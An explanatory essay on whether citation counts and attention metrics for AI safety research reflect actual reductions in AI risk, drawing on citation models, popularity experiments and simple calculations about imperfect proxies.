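# Whether citations and attention metrics track real reductions in AI risk

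## What is being measured, and what it is meant to stand for

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to make serious harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. A few of its papers, tools and authors receive most of the citations, downloads and public attention. People who fund this research, hire for it or do it want to know whether the same few also account for most of the reduction in risk. No database records harm avoided, so all the evidence is indirect, and it helps to be exact about what each metric measures.

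A work's citation count is the number of later works that list it in their references. Analysts also average these counts by country. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, an online page of research statistics, articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author average 48.1 citations, and those with a Chinese author average 35.5.

Attention metrics count news stories, social media posts, views, downloads or repository stars (the bookmarks that programmers give to software projects). For papers, Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, publishes a weighted count of mentions in sources including news, blogs, social media and policy documents. It warns that attention can be negative. The company renamed this count from the Altmetric score to the Altmetric Attention Score to make clear that it shows volume and likely reach, "not quality or impact", according to Digital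 Science's *The Altmetric Score is Now the Altmetric Attention Score*.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small share of cases holds a large share of the total. *How much does performance differ between people?*, an informal literature review by Daniel and Todd, estimates that among fiction authors with at least six weeks on the New York Times bestseller list, the top 1% hold about 46% of all the weeks. Career citations are much less concentrated. The top 1% of scientists get about 7% of them, compared with 3.7% of output for the top 1% of workers in jobs like cooking. The 7% comes from a model fitted to physicists who had published for at least twenty years, and few AI safety researchers have careers that long. Among scientists with above-average citations to their papers in *Nature*, the top 1% hold 26% of those citations. "Heavy-tailed" therefore covers a wide range, and Daniel and Todd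 advise asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether there is one.

Citations and attention are at most proxies for risk reduction, meaning that people measure them in place of something they cannot measure directly. Risk reduction is the fall in the probability or severity of serious harm from AI that a piece of work causes. It is a form of counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If a passer-by reports a fire that a neighbour would have reported a minute later, the passer-by's counterfactual impact is to prevent only one minute of burning.

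### From a paper to lower risk

Suppose a paper describes a way of wording requests that makes a chatbot give out weapons instructions it would normally refuse. For the paper to lower risk, someone has to notice it and use it, say by building a test around the method. The test then has to change a system or a rule, such as when a developer retrains the model or a regulator requires the test before release. Finally, that change has to prevent harm by stopping someone who would otherwise have got the instructions and acted on them.

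In *What is the theory of change behind writing papers about AI safety?*, Kajus (2025) asked the forum LessWrong how papers were supposed to have an effect. Esben Kran replied that other researchers build on them, developers apply them, journalists treat them as a source of truth, and lobbyists and officials use them to shape policy. Kran thought direct improvements to deployed models were "probably rarer than people imagine" and mostly involved testing before release. This is one person's impression, but it concerns the most direct way a paper could make a system safer.

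Attention metrics measure whether people noticed a paper and little else. Altmetric's total includes mentions in policy documents, which come later in the chain from publication to reduced risk, but it combines them with all other mentions.

Citing a work falls somewhere between noticing it and using it. Evaluators who rely on citations assume that the citing author took something from the cited work. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) makes that assumption explicit and collects the evidence against it. In the studies it reviews, up to half of citations are perfunctory (routine mentions that contribute nothing to the argument) and up to 40% are persuasive (included to lend the author's case authority).

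The largest body of direct evidence comes from *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 9,380 authors across many fields. They rated how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers, using a five-point scale. They rated 54% of the 17,154 references as having minor or very minor influence, and these were mostly references to lightly cited papers. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% at one citation to 15.6% at 1,000 and 20.6% at 10,000.

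If those estimates hold, a paper with 1,000 citations has had a major influence on about 156 later papers, and it would take some 2,500 papers with one citation each to match it. Influence on other researchers would then be distributed more unequally than citations. However, the ratings are the authors' own recollections, and people may credit a famous paper more readily than an obscure one. "Influence" here also means influence on another paper, which in AI safety does not by itself change a system.

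*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of what makes safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) catch on, uses citations per unit of time since publication as its main proxy for adoption, partly because the citation-based measures it considered correlate almost perfectly with each other. That is a fair reason to pick one of these measures over another, but it has no bearing on whether any of them tracks use by developers. For example, a company that runs a benchmark before every release but publishes nothing about it adds no citations.

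Changes to systems and rules leave some traces. Developers publish system cards that report how they tested a model before or at release, and governments name research in official documents, standards and laws. These records are incomplete because a developer can use an idea without naming its source. Safety papers seldom report whether their results led to such changes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 of them from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system.

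No metric directly measures the harm a paper prevents. If the work succeeded, the harm did not happen, and nobody can rerun history without the paper to see whether it would have. The worst harms are also rare, which makes a reduction in their probability hard to detect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe reliability in "nines": a system that works with probability $p$ has $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Going from three to four cuts the chance of failure tenfold. Yet 1,000 independent trials without a failure would occur about 37% of the time with the worse system and 90% of the time with the better one, so even a perfect record of that length is weak evidence that the improvement is real. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there is no series of trials.

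Safety tests can only partly substitute for the missing observations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be. Risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, so a model's pass rate can improve without its most severe failures becoming less likely.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would also object to the chain. They argue that asking every researcher to trace a direct line from their work to a prevented failure assumes linear causation, whereas accidents in complex systems have many diffuse causes. A paper might make safety features cheaper, improve a company's safety culture, or supply an idea that officials use in a crisis years later. This seems right, so the chain will miss some real effects. It is still useful for working out what a given metric measures, and diffuse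 contributions are, if anything, harder to detect in citation counts than direct ones.

### Shape, rank and sign

The claim that a few highly cited works account for most of the reduction in AI risk involves three separate questions. The question of shape is whether risk reduction is spread as unequally across works as citations are. The question of rank is whether the most cited works also reduce risk the most. The question of sign is whether a highly cited work lowered risk at all. The table uses an invented example to show that these questions can have different answers. It lists four papers, their citations, and three possible sets of effects on risk, in arbitrary units that total 100 in each set.

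| Paper | Citations | Equal effects | Reversed order | Harmful leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 28 | 1 | −60 |
| B | 60 | 26 | 3 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 24 | 6 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 22 | 90 | 20 |

With equal effects, citations put the papers in the right order but greatly exaggerate the differences between them. In the reversed case, impact is exactly as unequal as citations suggest, but the paper with 90% of the total impact is one that almost nobody cited. Evidence that impact is heavy-tailed therefore does not by itself show that the most cited papers are the ones with the most impact.

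In the last column, Paper B again holds 90% of the total, though it did only 56% of the good (90 of the 160 units that papers B, C and D contributed). Daniel and Todd point out this weakness in their own preferred measure. Negative values pull the total toward zero and inflate the top paper's share, and if the total is exactly zero, the share is undefined. So a claim like "the top 1% of papers account for most of the risk reduction" has no clear meaning until we know how much of the literature does harm.

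Riedel and Deibel compiled research on the safety of "transformative" AI, along with citation counts, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, partly to help donors compare organisations. They gave an early warning that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Their rankings also depended heavily on where they drew the edge of the field, because borderline topics such as autonomous vehicles have wider audiences and can dominate the top of the list.

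Research meant to improve safety could still increase risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the standard reason, which is that a method can raise a model's score on a safety metric while also making the model more capable. They call the second effect a capabilities externality and regard its consequences for safety as mixed, since a more capable model can avoid some mistakes but can also do more damage. A better safety score therefore does not establish that total risk fell.

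A different argument applies even to research with no such side effect. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that safety measures are optional when regulation is weak, so cautious developers adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones skip them and pull ahead. This assumes that higher safety standards slow a developer down. Some surely do, but Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, among other contributions, cutting the cost of safety features, and a measure that costs almost nothing gives reckless developers little advantage. The argument is better read as a reason to ask who adopts a result, and at what cost, than as a judgment on the whole field.

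### Four views of the metrics

One view is that citations are noisy but informative. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (2013) compares them to the "wisdom of crowds": any one author may cite carelessly, but many roughly independent judgements are meaningful together. It also separates a paper's impact, which is its actual influence on surrounding research, from its quality, which is how well the work was done. The wisdom-of-crowds argument depends on the judgements being independent. Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise, the random scatter in what authors choose to cite, from bias, a systematic lean toward, say, statistically significant results. Noise tends to cancel out over hundreds of citations, but bias does not, nor does the effect of copying references from other papers. Some citations are also warnings about flawed results rather than endorsements, as *Citation Statistics* (2009)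 notes.

A more sceptical view is that citations are unequal mostly because of popularity and luck. On this view, well-known works attract more citations because they are well known, and small early differences grow. If so, the order of the list might carry some information, but the size of the gaps carries very little. In Daniel and Todd's reading of the physics data, however, luck dominates the citations of a single paper but largely averages out over a long career, so the sceptical view may be much stronger for papers than for people.

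Others suspect that safety papers are cited partly for advancing capabilities. Many more people work on making AI useful than on making it safe, and they will cite a safety method that also helps them. Training models on human feedback is the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and Mazeika observed in 2022 that fitting a model to users' preferences can amount to making it generally more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

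The last view is that direct signs of use are better measures than citations or attention. A mention in a system card or a regulation is closer to an actual reduction in risk, and it can capture work that academic counts miss. There may be a good deal of such work, because researchers worried about existential risk from AI have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. But use doesn't prove that the work reduced risk, since a developer can adopt a test that catches nothing important or one it would have built anyway.

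### Why it matters for hiring, funding and choosing research

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of the Daniel and Todd review for people planning careers, argues that where output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, moving from the 80th percentile of a field to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. Employers in such a field should spend heavily on advertising jobs and selecting candidates, while careful selection brings less benefit where output is more even.

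All of this depends on what "output" means. 80,000 Hours notes that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for instance if everyone cites whichever paper already has the most citations. It still expects scientific productivity to be heavy-tailed for other reasons, such as that any number of people can use a result once it exists. But a funder who assumes that differences in citations match differences in the value of the work might waste money by paying ten times as much for a researcher whose work is only slightly better. If citations rank researchers in the wrong order, the money goes to the wrong people, and if the highly cited work increases risk, the money funds harm.

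Hiring and funding decisions also depend on predicting future work, and unequal past results don't always help with that. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a lottery, which produces very unequal winnings even though last year's winner is no more likely than anyone else to win this year. In science, however, Daniel and Todd report that past citations predict both later citations and major awards such as the Nobel Prize. A university that wants future citations therefore has good reason to look at past ones. A funder who wants to reduce AI risk must also assume that citations and risk reduction go together. The career data in the review cannot test that assumption, because they record papers, citations and prizes rather than reductions in risk.

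## Models of why citation counts are so unequal

There are two main explanations for why a few papers get so many of the citations. The first is that papers start out equal, but the more a paper is cited, the more new citations it attracts. The second is that papers differ from the start in whatever makes people cite them. Both can produce similar citation counts, but only under the second could the most cited paper be there on merit.

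### Price's model

In 1976, Derek de Solla Price proposed the classic version of the first explanation, which he called cumulative advantage. Papers that already have many citations gain more because of it. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) presents a slightly generalised form of the model and works out what it implies for early and late papers.

Papers appear one at a time, and each cites $m$ earlier papers on average. The chance that a new paper cites a particular earlier one is proportional to $k + r$, where $k$ is the number of citations the earlier paper already has and $r$ is a positive constant. The constant gives uncited papers a chance of getting their first citation, and a larger $r$ makes existing citations matter less. With $r = 1$, a paper with 99 citations is 100 times as likely as an uncited paper to get the next citation, while with $r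 = 6.38$ it is about 17 times as likely.

The model includes nothing about the content of the papers, but it still produces a heavy tail that follows a power law. Among highly cited papers, the fraction with $k$ citations is proportional to $k^{-a}$, where $a = 2 + r/m$. If $a$ is 2.28, papers with 200 citations are about a fifth as common as papers with 100.

Taken literally, the rule that authors cite papers in proportion to their existing citations requires authors to know the citation count of every paper in their field. Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review*, describes a more believable way this could happen. An author picks a paper more or less at random, then cites either that paper or something from its reference list. Much-cited papers appear in more reference lists, so authors who work this way will roughly follow the rule without looking up citation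 counts.

Newman's contribution was to ask how many citations the model gives a paper according to its place in the queue. Let $t$ be a paper's position in order of publication, running from 0 for the first paper in the field to 1 for the latest. The average number of citations is then

$$r\left(t^{-1/(a-1)} - 1\right).$$

To test this, Newman took 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that barely existed in physics before 1998, and followed them to 2008. He estimated $a = 2.28$ and $r = 6.38$ from the overall distribution of citations, which left no free parameters in the formula. The formula then predicts an average of about 227 citations for a paper at $t = 0.01$ (the 24th to appear), 32 at $t = 0.1$, and 4.6 at $t = 0.5$.

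The data look much like this. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the most recent tenth 0.08. The formula gives averages of about 124 for the earliest tenth and 22 for the second. Part of the early advantage comes from how Newman built the data set, which consists of five well-cited early works and the papers that cite them. Two of those works, with 2,623 and 2,579 citations, account for about a fifth of the earliest tenth's total. Without them, its average would drop to about 80, still about three times the second tenth's.

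Some later papers were cited much more than the model predicts. Newman measured how many standard deviations each paper's citation count was above the average for papers published around the same time. By this measure, a 2006 paper with only 63 citations scored 7.2, slightly above the 7.1 of the most cited paper in the field.

Five years later, Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, checked whether papers that stood out in this way had gone on to be highly cited. The fifty that stood out most had gained a median of 238 citations, against about 16 in randomly drawn control groups. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the control groups matched the fifty only on total citations, and a group could reach that total with a few highly cited papers and many rarely cited ones. Relative growth is a fairer test. The fifty papers' citation counts typically grew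 by a factor of 5.2, compared with 2.2 for the control groups and 2.5 for the fifty papers with the most citations at the start. Comparing a paper with others of its own age therefore adds information that is missing from the raw count, although it still predicts only citations.

### Why timing matters in a young field

An advantage for early papers should matter most in a young field that has grown very fast, as AI safety has. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The model labelled 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety, 101 from 2023 and 999 from 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. The 215 papers from 2019 to 2023 are the first 9% of the 2,328 papers it labelled as AI safety.

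If these papers followed the curve that Newman fitted to network theory, timing alone would produce a fifty-fold gap in average citations. A paper from the start of 2023 ($t = 0.05$) would average 60 citations, and one from around the middle of the 2026 batch ($t = 0.8$) would average 1.2.

The real gap could be much smaller, because the model applies only to a field that mostly cites itself. Newman found no first-mover effect among papers on adult neural stem cells, apparently because they belonged to an older literature on neural stem cells in general. AI safety papers made up 4.2% of the papers accepted at the three conferences, and they presumably cite many ordinary machine learning papers. The conference data also leave out the preprints, reports and blog posts where much safety work appears. But some topics within AI safety are newer than the field itself. The data contain almost nothing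 from the early years on dangerous-capability tests or deceptive models, so the first papers on those topics may have their own first-mover advantage. It would make sense to compare papers only with others on the same topic and of about the same age.

Being first can also be a real contribution, and Newman points out that citing a paper because it opened up an area is usually appropriate. But if another group would have published the same idea three months later, the first paper only made the idea available three months sooner, while its citation advantage could last indefinitely.

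### Models in which papers differ from the start

Price's model implies that papers of the same age should have fairly similar citation counts. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, reviews measurements showing that these counts vary far more than the model allows. The papers' citation histories also diverge, and some papers, known as sleeping beauties, start gaining citations faster long after publication.

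One way to fix this is to give each paper a "fitness", a number describing how readily it attracts citations. A late paper with high fitness can then overtake an early one with low fitness. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combine fitness with two other ingredients. The chance that a paper gets cited at a given time is proportional to its fitness, multiplied by the citations it already has, multiplied by an ageing term that eventually fades as the paper's ideas pass into later work. Solving the model gives a paper's lifetime total:

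$$c^{\infty} = m\left(e^{\lambda} - 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers and $m$, the average number of references in a paper, is set at 30. How quickly a paper gets noticed or goes out of date affects when its citations arrive but drops out of the total.

In this model, a paper's final citation count depends only on its fitness, $\lambda$, but the relationship is exponential. A paper with $\lambda = 1$ ends up with about 52 citations and one with $\lambda = 4$ with about 1,600, so a fourfold difference in fitness becomes a 31-fold difference in citations. Even if fitness were identical to merit, citation counts would exaggerate the gaps between papers.

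Wang and colleagues say that they bypass a paper's intrinsic value and treat fitness as a measure of how the research community responds to the paper. That response can depend on fashion or on who wrote the paper. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of leading AI conferences, used a language model to account for each paper's text and found that papers by authors with more central positions in the research network still did better in citations. This finding is not conclusive, because well-connected authors might also write better papers in ways that a language model misses, but it is a good reason not to treat fitness as a measure of quality.

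A paper's fitness is also hard to estimate while the paper is young. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, and 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range 25 years later. Critics replied that assuming the count would not change after year five gave more accurate predictions. Wang and colleagues answered that the fitting procedure needed safeguards against fitting noise, as Traag (2022) recounts in *Citation models and research evaluation*. The most cited papers are the hardest to predict. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) examined 4,669 physics papers from the same decade and argue that ten years of data would very likely not be enough to forecast the fifty-year counts of the highly cited ones, because those papers did not stand out early. Most AI safety papers are less than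 five years old, so their present counts may be a poor guide even to their future counts.

Differences in merit can also produce a heavy tail, even without any effect from popularity. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of several factors, such as time, drive, computing power, good collaborators and a sense for which problems matter. A researcher who is 1.5 times as good as average on each of eight such factors would produce about 26 times the average output ($1.5^8$). If the factors added instead, the same researcher would produce 1.5 times the average. Multiplying also means that a near-zero on one factor makes the output low, however strong the others are. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution. Output therefore tends to be lognormal, meaning that its distribution is skewed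 but its logarithm follows a bell curve.

This argument has some merit, since researchers need both time and ideas to get much done. But it applies to real output, and doesn't show that citations track that output. The path from a paper to lower risk is also roughly multiplicative. Someone must notice the paper and use it, the use must change a system or rule, and that change must prevent harm. If any of these four steps fails, the paper doesn't reduce risk by this route. Impact could therefore be even more unequal than citations, and concentrated in different papers.

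### Why skewed counts cannot settle the matter

The shape of the distribution of citation counts doesn't reveal which process produced it. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014), a review of research on how advantage leads to further advantage, explains that a power law is consistent with cumulative advantage but that many other processes also produce one. A heavy tail is therefore only weak evidence for cumulative advantage, though the absence of one would count against it.

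The exact form of the tail doesn't help much either. In Redner's data on 353,268 physics papers and 3.1 million citations, a paper's chance of getting a new citation rose almost in proportion to the citations it already had. In Price's model that should produce a power law, but a lognormal curve fitted the counts better. Traag reviewed several decades of such studies and concludes that citations are approximately lognormal, and that the heavier tails in some data sets most likely come from mixing papers of different ages or fields.

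Researchers have often tried to detect cumulative advantage more directly by checking whether papers with more citations go on to gain more. Traag shows that this also fails, because papers that attract citations at different constant rates produce the same pattern. If one paper attracts 2 citations a year and another attracts 20, regardless of their popularity, they have 10 and 100 after five years. In the sixth year they gain 2 and 20, so the paper with ten times the citations gains ten times as many new ones. A skewed distribution of citations may just reflect a skewed distribution of those rates.

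Golosovsky reaches the same conclusion for a general class of models. In a simulation of 400,000 papers, each paper had a fixed fitness and gained citations at random at a rate set by its fitness and age, with no popularity effect. When Golosovsky grouped the papers by their current count, the average number of new citations still rose in proportion to that count plus about one, which is Price's rule with $r = 1$. This happened because papers with high counts mostly have high fitness. Someone who looked only at average growth could not distinguish this simulation from one in which all papers start out equal.

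There are other reasons to think popularity plays some part. Scholars report finding literature by following references, and researchers have run experiments on popularity in other settings. But researchers can't tell from the citation record how much of the inequality is due to merit and how much to popularity. A paper's underlying citation rate can also be high for other reasons, such as a large number of people working on a related topic.

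Where people publish also affects how unequal citations are. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) compares preprints (papers posted online before or without journal publication) with journal articles in related fields, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have equal citation counts and approaches 1 when one paper has all the citations. Citations to preprints were more unequal in every category studied. Readers facing many unfiltered papers may rely more on famous names, or journals may screen out work that nobody would have cited. In either case, a field that relies heavily on preprints, as AI safety does, may have especially unequal citations for reasons unrelated to how unequal its real contributions are.

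Traag describes an extreme case in which all the articles in a journal could be of equal quality, and the large differences in their citation counts pure noise. The journal's average would then be a better guide to an article's quality than the article's own count. Few people would believe this of any actual journal, but we cannot rule it out from citation counts alone, because nobody observes research quality directly.

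### When a higher count suggests a weaker paper

In the models described so far, popularity only weakens the connection between citations and merit. Under some conditions, popularity can reverse the connection, so that within some range of citation counts, papers with more citations are worse on average.

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) demonstrates this with a small simulation in which 1,000 authors choose, one after another, which of ten papers to cite. A paper's appeal is its quality plus $b$ times its share of the citations so far, and more appealing papers are more likely to get the next citation. With $b = 2$, papers that ended up with more citations were better on average across the whole range. At $b = 3$, the relationship flattened in the middle, and at $b = 4$, papers with moderately high counts were worse on average than papers with somewhat lower counts.

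When citations strongly attract more citations, a mediocre paper that gets lucky early can rise a long way. Good papers with bad early luck get stuck just below the lucky mediocre ones. Only papers that are both good and lucky reach the very top, because some authors keep choosing better papers to cite. The relationship between quality and citations is therefore positive again at the top.

The simulation was meant to explain a pattern in two surveys, in which academics in management and psychology saw pairs of papers from their own field and chose the better one. Citation counts correlated with votes at 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology, but between about 250 and 400 citations the fitted curve dipped in management and was nearly flat in psychology. Each survey covered only about 64 papers, most of them chosen because they were among the most cited in their journals, so the surveys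 are weak evidence about any one part of the curve. They support the existence of a dip less strongly than the simulation supports its possibility, and the study calls them exploratory.

In an earlier model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which the same article summarises, the problem occurs among the most extreme successes. The strength of feedback varies more from case to case than merit does. The most extreme successes then tend to come from the cases where feedback is strongest, and their average merit can be lower than that of the runners-up. Liu found something similar among 8,297 acts in the American pop charts. Acts that reached the top 20 did worse with their next single, on average, than acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th.

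This version seems more worrying for AI safety. A method that anyone building a chatbot can use has far more potential citers than a paper on verifying an international agreement, so feedback probably varies a lot between topics. If it varies more than merit does, the very highest counts may mainly show which topics have the biggest audiences.

Reversals can occur even without feedback. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) studies a model in which performance is skill plus noise, and shows that the average skill of those selected can rise and then fall as selection becomes stricter. This can happen when luck has a heavier tail than skill, because a sufficiently extreme result is then more likely to come from extreme luck than from extreme skill.

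### What an imperfect proxy can tell a funder

Suppose that none of these reversals happen, and that citations are a decent but imperfect proxy for impact. We can then calculate how much the citation counts of the most cited papers would tell us about their impact. The standard assumption is that the logarithms of citations and impact are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the expected value of one changes linearly with the other. The bell curve is about right for citations, given Traag's conclusion, but it is a guess for impact.

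Suppose the correlation between log citations and log impact is $\rho = 0.5$. A paper at the 99th percentile for citations is 2.33 standard deviations above average in log citations. Its expected log impact is half that, or 1.16 standard deviations above average, which is about the 88th percentile. Individual papers scatter around this expectation with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.87$. The paper therefore has a 9% chance of being in the top 1% for impact, which would require its log impact to exceed the expected value by another 1.16.

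| Correlation of log citations and log impact | Percentile of expected log impact, for a paper at the 99th citation percentile | Chance that the paper is in the top 1% for impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 76th | 4% |
| 0.5 | 88th | 9% |
| 0.7 | 95th | 16% |
| 0.9 | 98th | 30% |

A 9% chance is nine times the chance for a paper picked at random, so a funder with nothing else to go on should look at citations. But a paper exactly at the 99th percentile for citations still probably isn't among the most important. Of the top 1% of papers by citations, about 13% would also be in the top 1% for impact, so about 87% of the most important papers would rank lower for citations.

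Nobody has measured this correlation for risk reduction. Traag reports correlations as low as 0.3 between citations and expert ratings of individual papers, but expert ratings are themselves a proxy. The correlation would be exactly 0.5 if log impact were the sum of four independent and equally variable parts, one for each step from a paper to lower risk, and citations captured the first part, noticing, perfectly and the others not at all. That value seems not obviously too high or too low, since citations capture noticing imperfectly but may also carry some information about use.

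Even a high correlation between citations and impact doesn't determine how unequal impact is. The best paper could have twice the impact of the typical one, or a thousand times. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.5 and changes only the spread of impact. Within a single field and year, the standard deviation of log citations is about 1.14, according to one of the studies that Traag reviews. Each row sets the standard deviation of log impact to a multiple of that.

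| Spread of log impact, compared with log citations | Share of total impact from the top 1% of papers by impact | Share of total impact from the top 1% of papers by citations | Ratio of expected impact between two papers, if one has 100 times the citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 4% | 2% | 3 |
| Equal | 12% | 4% | 10 |
| Twice | 48% | 12% | 100 |
| Three times | 86% | 27% | 1,000 |

All four rows are compatible with the same citation data. Citation gaps greatly overstate the expected gaps in impact in the first row and understate them in the last. If each step in the four-step example varies as much as citations do, the result is the third row, where the top 1% by impact account for nearly half the total but the top 1% by citations account for only 12%.

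The most cited 1% of papers don't produce most of the impact in any of these rows. The most cited 10% would account for 24% of the impact if impact had the same spread as citations, and 67% if it had three times the spread. So even the most cited 10% produce most of the impact only if citations have a respectable correlation with impact and impact is much more unequal than citations. With a correlation of 0.9 and three times the spread, the top 1% by citations would account for 77% of the impact. The claim that they produce most of it therefore isn't absurd, but it needs much stronger assumptions than the fact that citations are unequal.

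The calculation also depends on the assumption that citations and impact are jointly normal, which guarantees that expected impact always rises with citations. This rules out the reversals that Denrell and Liu describe. Extreme values of citations and impact also coincide less often under joint normality than under some other distributions with the same correlation, so the figures for the top 1% are more sensitive to this assumption than those for the middle of the list.

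A more basic problem is that logarithms are defined only for positive numbers. A paper that changed nothing has zero impact, and one that made AI more dangerous has negative impact, so the model can't include either. Dropping the harmful papers would mean assuming that no highly cited work raised risk.

One repair is to use the model only for the size of a paper's effect and treat the direction separately. If a fraction $q$ of papers at some citation level are harmful, and harmful effects are about as large as helpful ones, the expected net effect is the expected size multiplied by $1 - 2q$. Suppose highly cited papers have effects ten times as large on average as ordinary papers. If 10% of the ordinary papers and 40% of the highly cited ones are harmful, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2, so the highly cited papers do only 2.5 times as much good on average. If more than half of the highly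 cited papers were harmful, they would increase risk overall, and a stronger correlation between citations and effect size would increase the harm.

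## Experiments on popularity and publicity

Experiments can help show how a paper would have done with a luckier start or more publicity, which citation records alone can't. Researchers can give the same item several independent starts, or find cases where some papers got publicity for reasons unrelated to their merit.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment with repeated starts. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started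 from zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so large differences between them had to come from small accidents that grew as people followed one another. The study defined a song's quality as its share of downloads among visitors who saw no counts, which measures what these listeners liked without others' influence.

The team ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in a grid in random order and then listing them from most to least downloaded. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that visitors who saw download counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first version and almost 50% in the second. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was 7% in the first version and 5% in the second. The Gini coefficient of downloads ranged from 0.28 to 0.42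 across the worlds in the first version and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Among visitors to the second version who saw no counts, it was 0.19.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, a magazine article about the experiment, Watts reports that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

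Changing the grid to a sorted list strengthened the popularity signal and raised the typical Gini coefficient from about 0.34 to 0.50. This widened the gaps between songs but left their average order almost unchanged, with average ranks in the two versions correlating at 0.93. Because those ranks were averaged over eight worlds, the same stability may not appear in a research field, which has only one history.

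Salganik and Watts then repeated the second version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the worlds seemed to diverge less. These participants each listened to twice as many songs, and Salganik and Watts suspect this kept good songs from going unnoticed. If research works the same way, luck should matter most in fields where people read only a small part of the published work.

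*Leading the Herd Astray* reports another experiment, in which researchers showed 12,207 participants an inverted ranking of songs by popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Downloading a song is a much more casual choice than citing a paper, since an author may have to defend a citation to reviewers. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. Music Lab therefore shows that popularity can influence choices, but measuring the size of its effect on citations requires studies of papers.

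### A newspaper strike and a daily list

Papers that make the news get more citations, but journalists might pick papers that would have been cited often anyway. The sociologist David Phillips and colleagues used a 1978 strike at the New York Times to check. From August to November, the newspaper printed a reduced edition for the record and did not sell it to the public. Its editors still chose medical research to cover, but almost nobody saw the coverage.

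According to UCSD (1991), the University of California, San Diego's announcement of the study, Phillips compared New England Journal of Medicine articles that the Times covered in 1979 with other articles of the same type in the same issue. The covered articles got 73% more citations in the first year and stayed ahead in each of the ten years after publication. Articles that the newspaper's editors picked during the strike got no comparable boost. This is good evidence that publicity itself mattered, but weaker evidence of how much, because one newspaper can't have covered many articles from one journal in three months.

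Fanelli (2012), in *Any publicity is better than none*, compared papers that British or Italian newspapers had covered with papers from the same journal that they had not. Coverage only in British newspapers was associated with about 88% more citations. Fanelli reports this as 63%, but that figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. Coverage only in Italian newspapers had no clear effect on total citations, but it raised the share that came from Italian authors. Fanelli sees this as a sign of publicity, since a better paper should gain citations everywhere. But Italian newspapers favoured research by Italians, whom other Italians may cite more anyway, and the analysis did not adjust for that.

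A larger natural experiment comes from arXiv, the main repository for physics preprints, which announces each day's new papers in a list ordered by submission time. In the early 2000s the astrophysics list averaged about thirty papers, and only the first two fitted on a screen. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) followed 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and counted their citations in 2008.

Many authors aimed for the top of the list by submitting just after the daily deadline. Papers that arrived in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those that arrived more than half an hour after it. Most of the advantage of a high position came from this self-promotion, probably because authors timed their submissions this way for papers they expected to do well.

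To isolate the effect of visibility, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that landed near the top but arrived late enough to suggest their authors didn't care about position. Late arrivals in the top three positions had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40. The boost for first position alone was 44% in astrophysics, and 38% and 71% in two areas of particle physics. This amounts to only three to five extra citations, from a single day's placement several years earlier.

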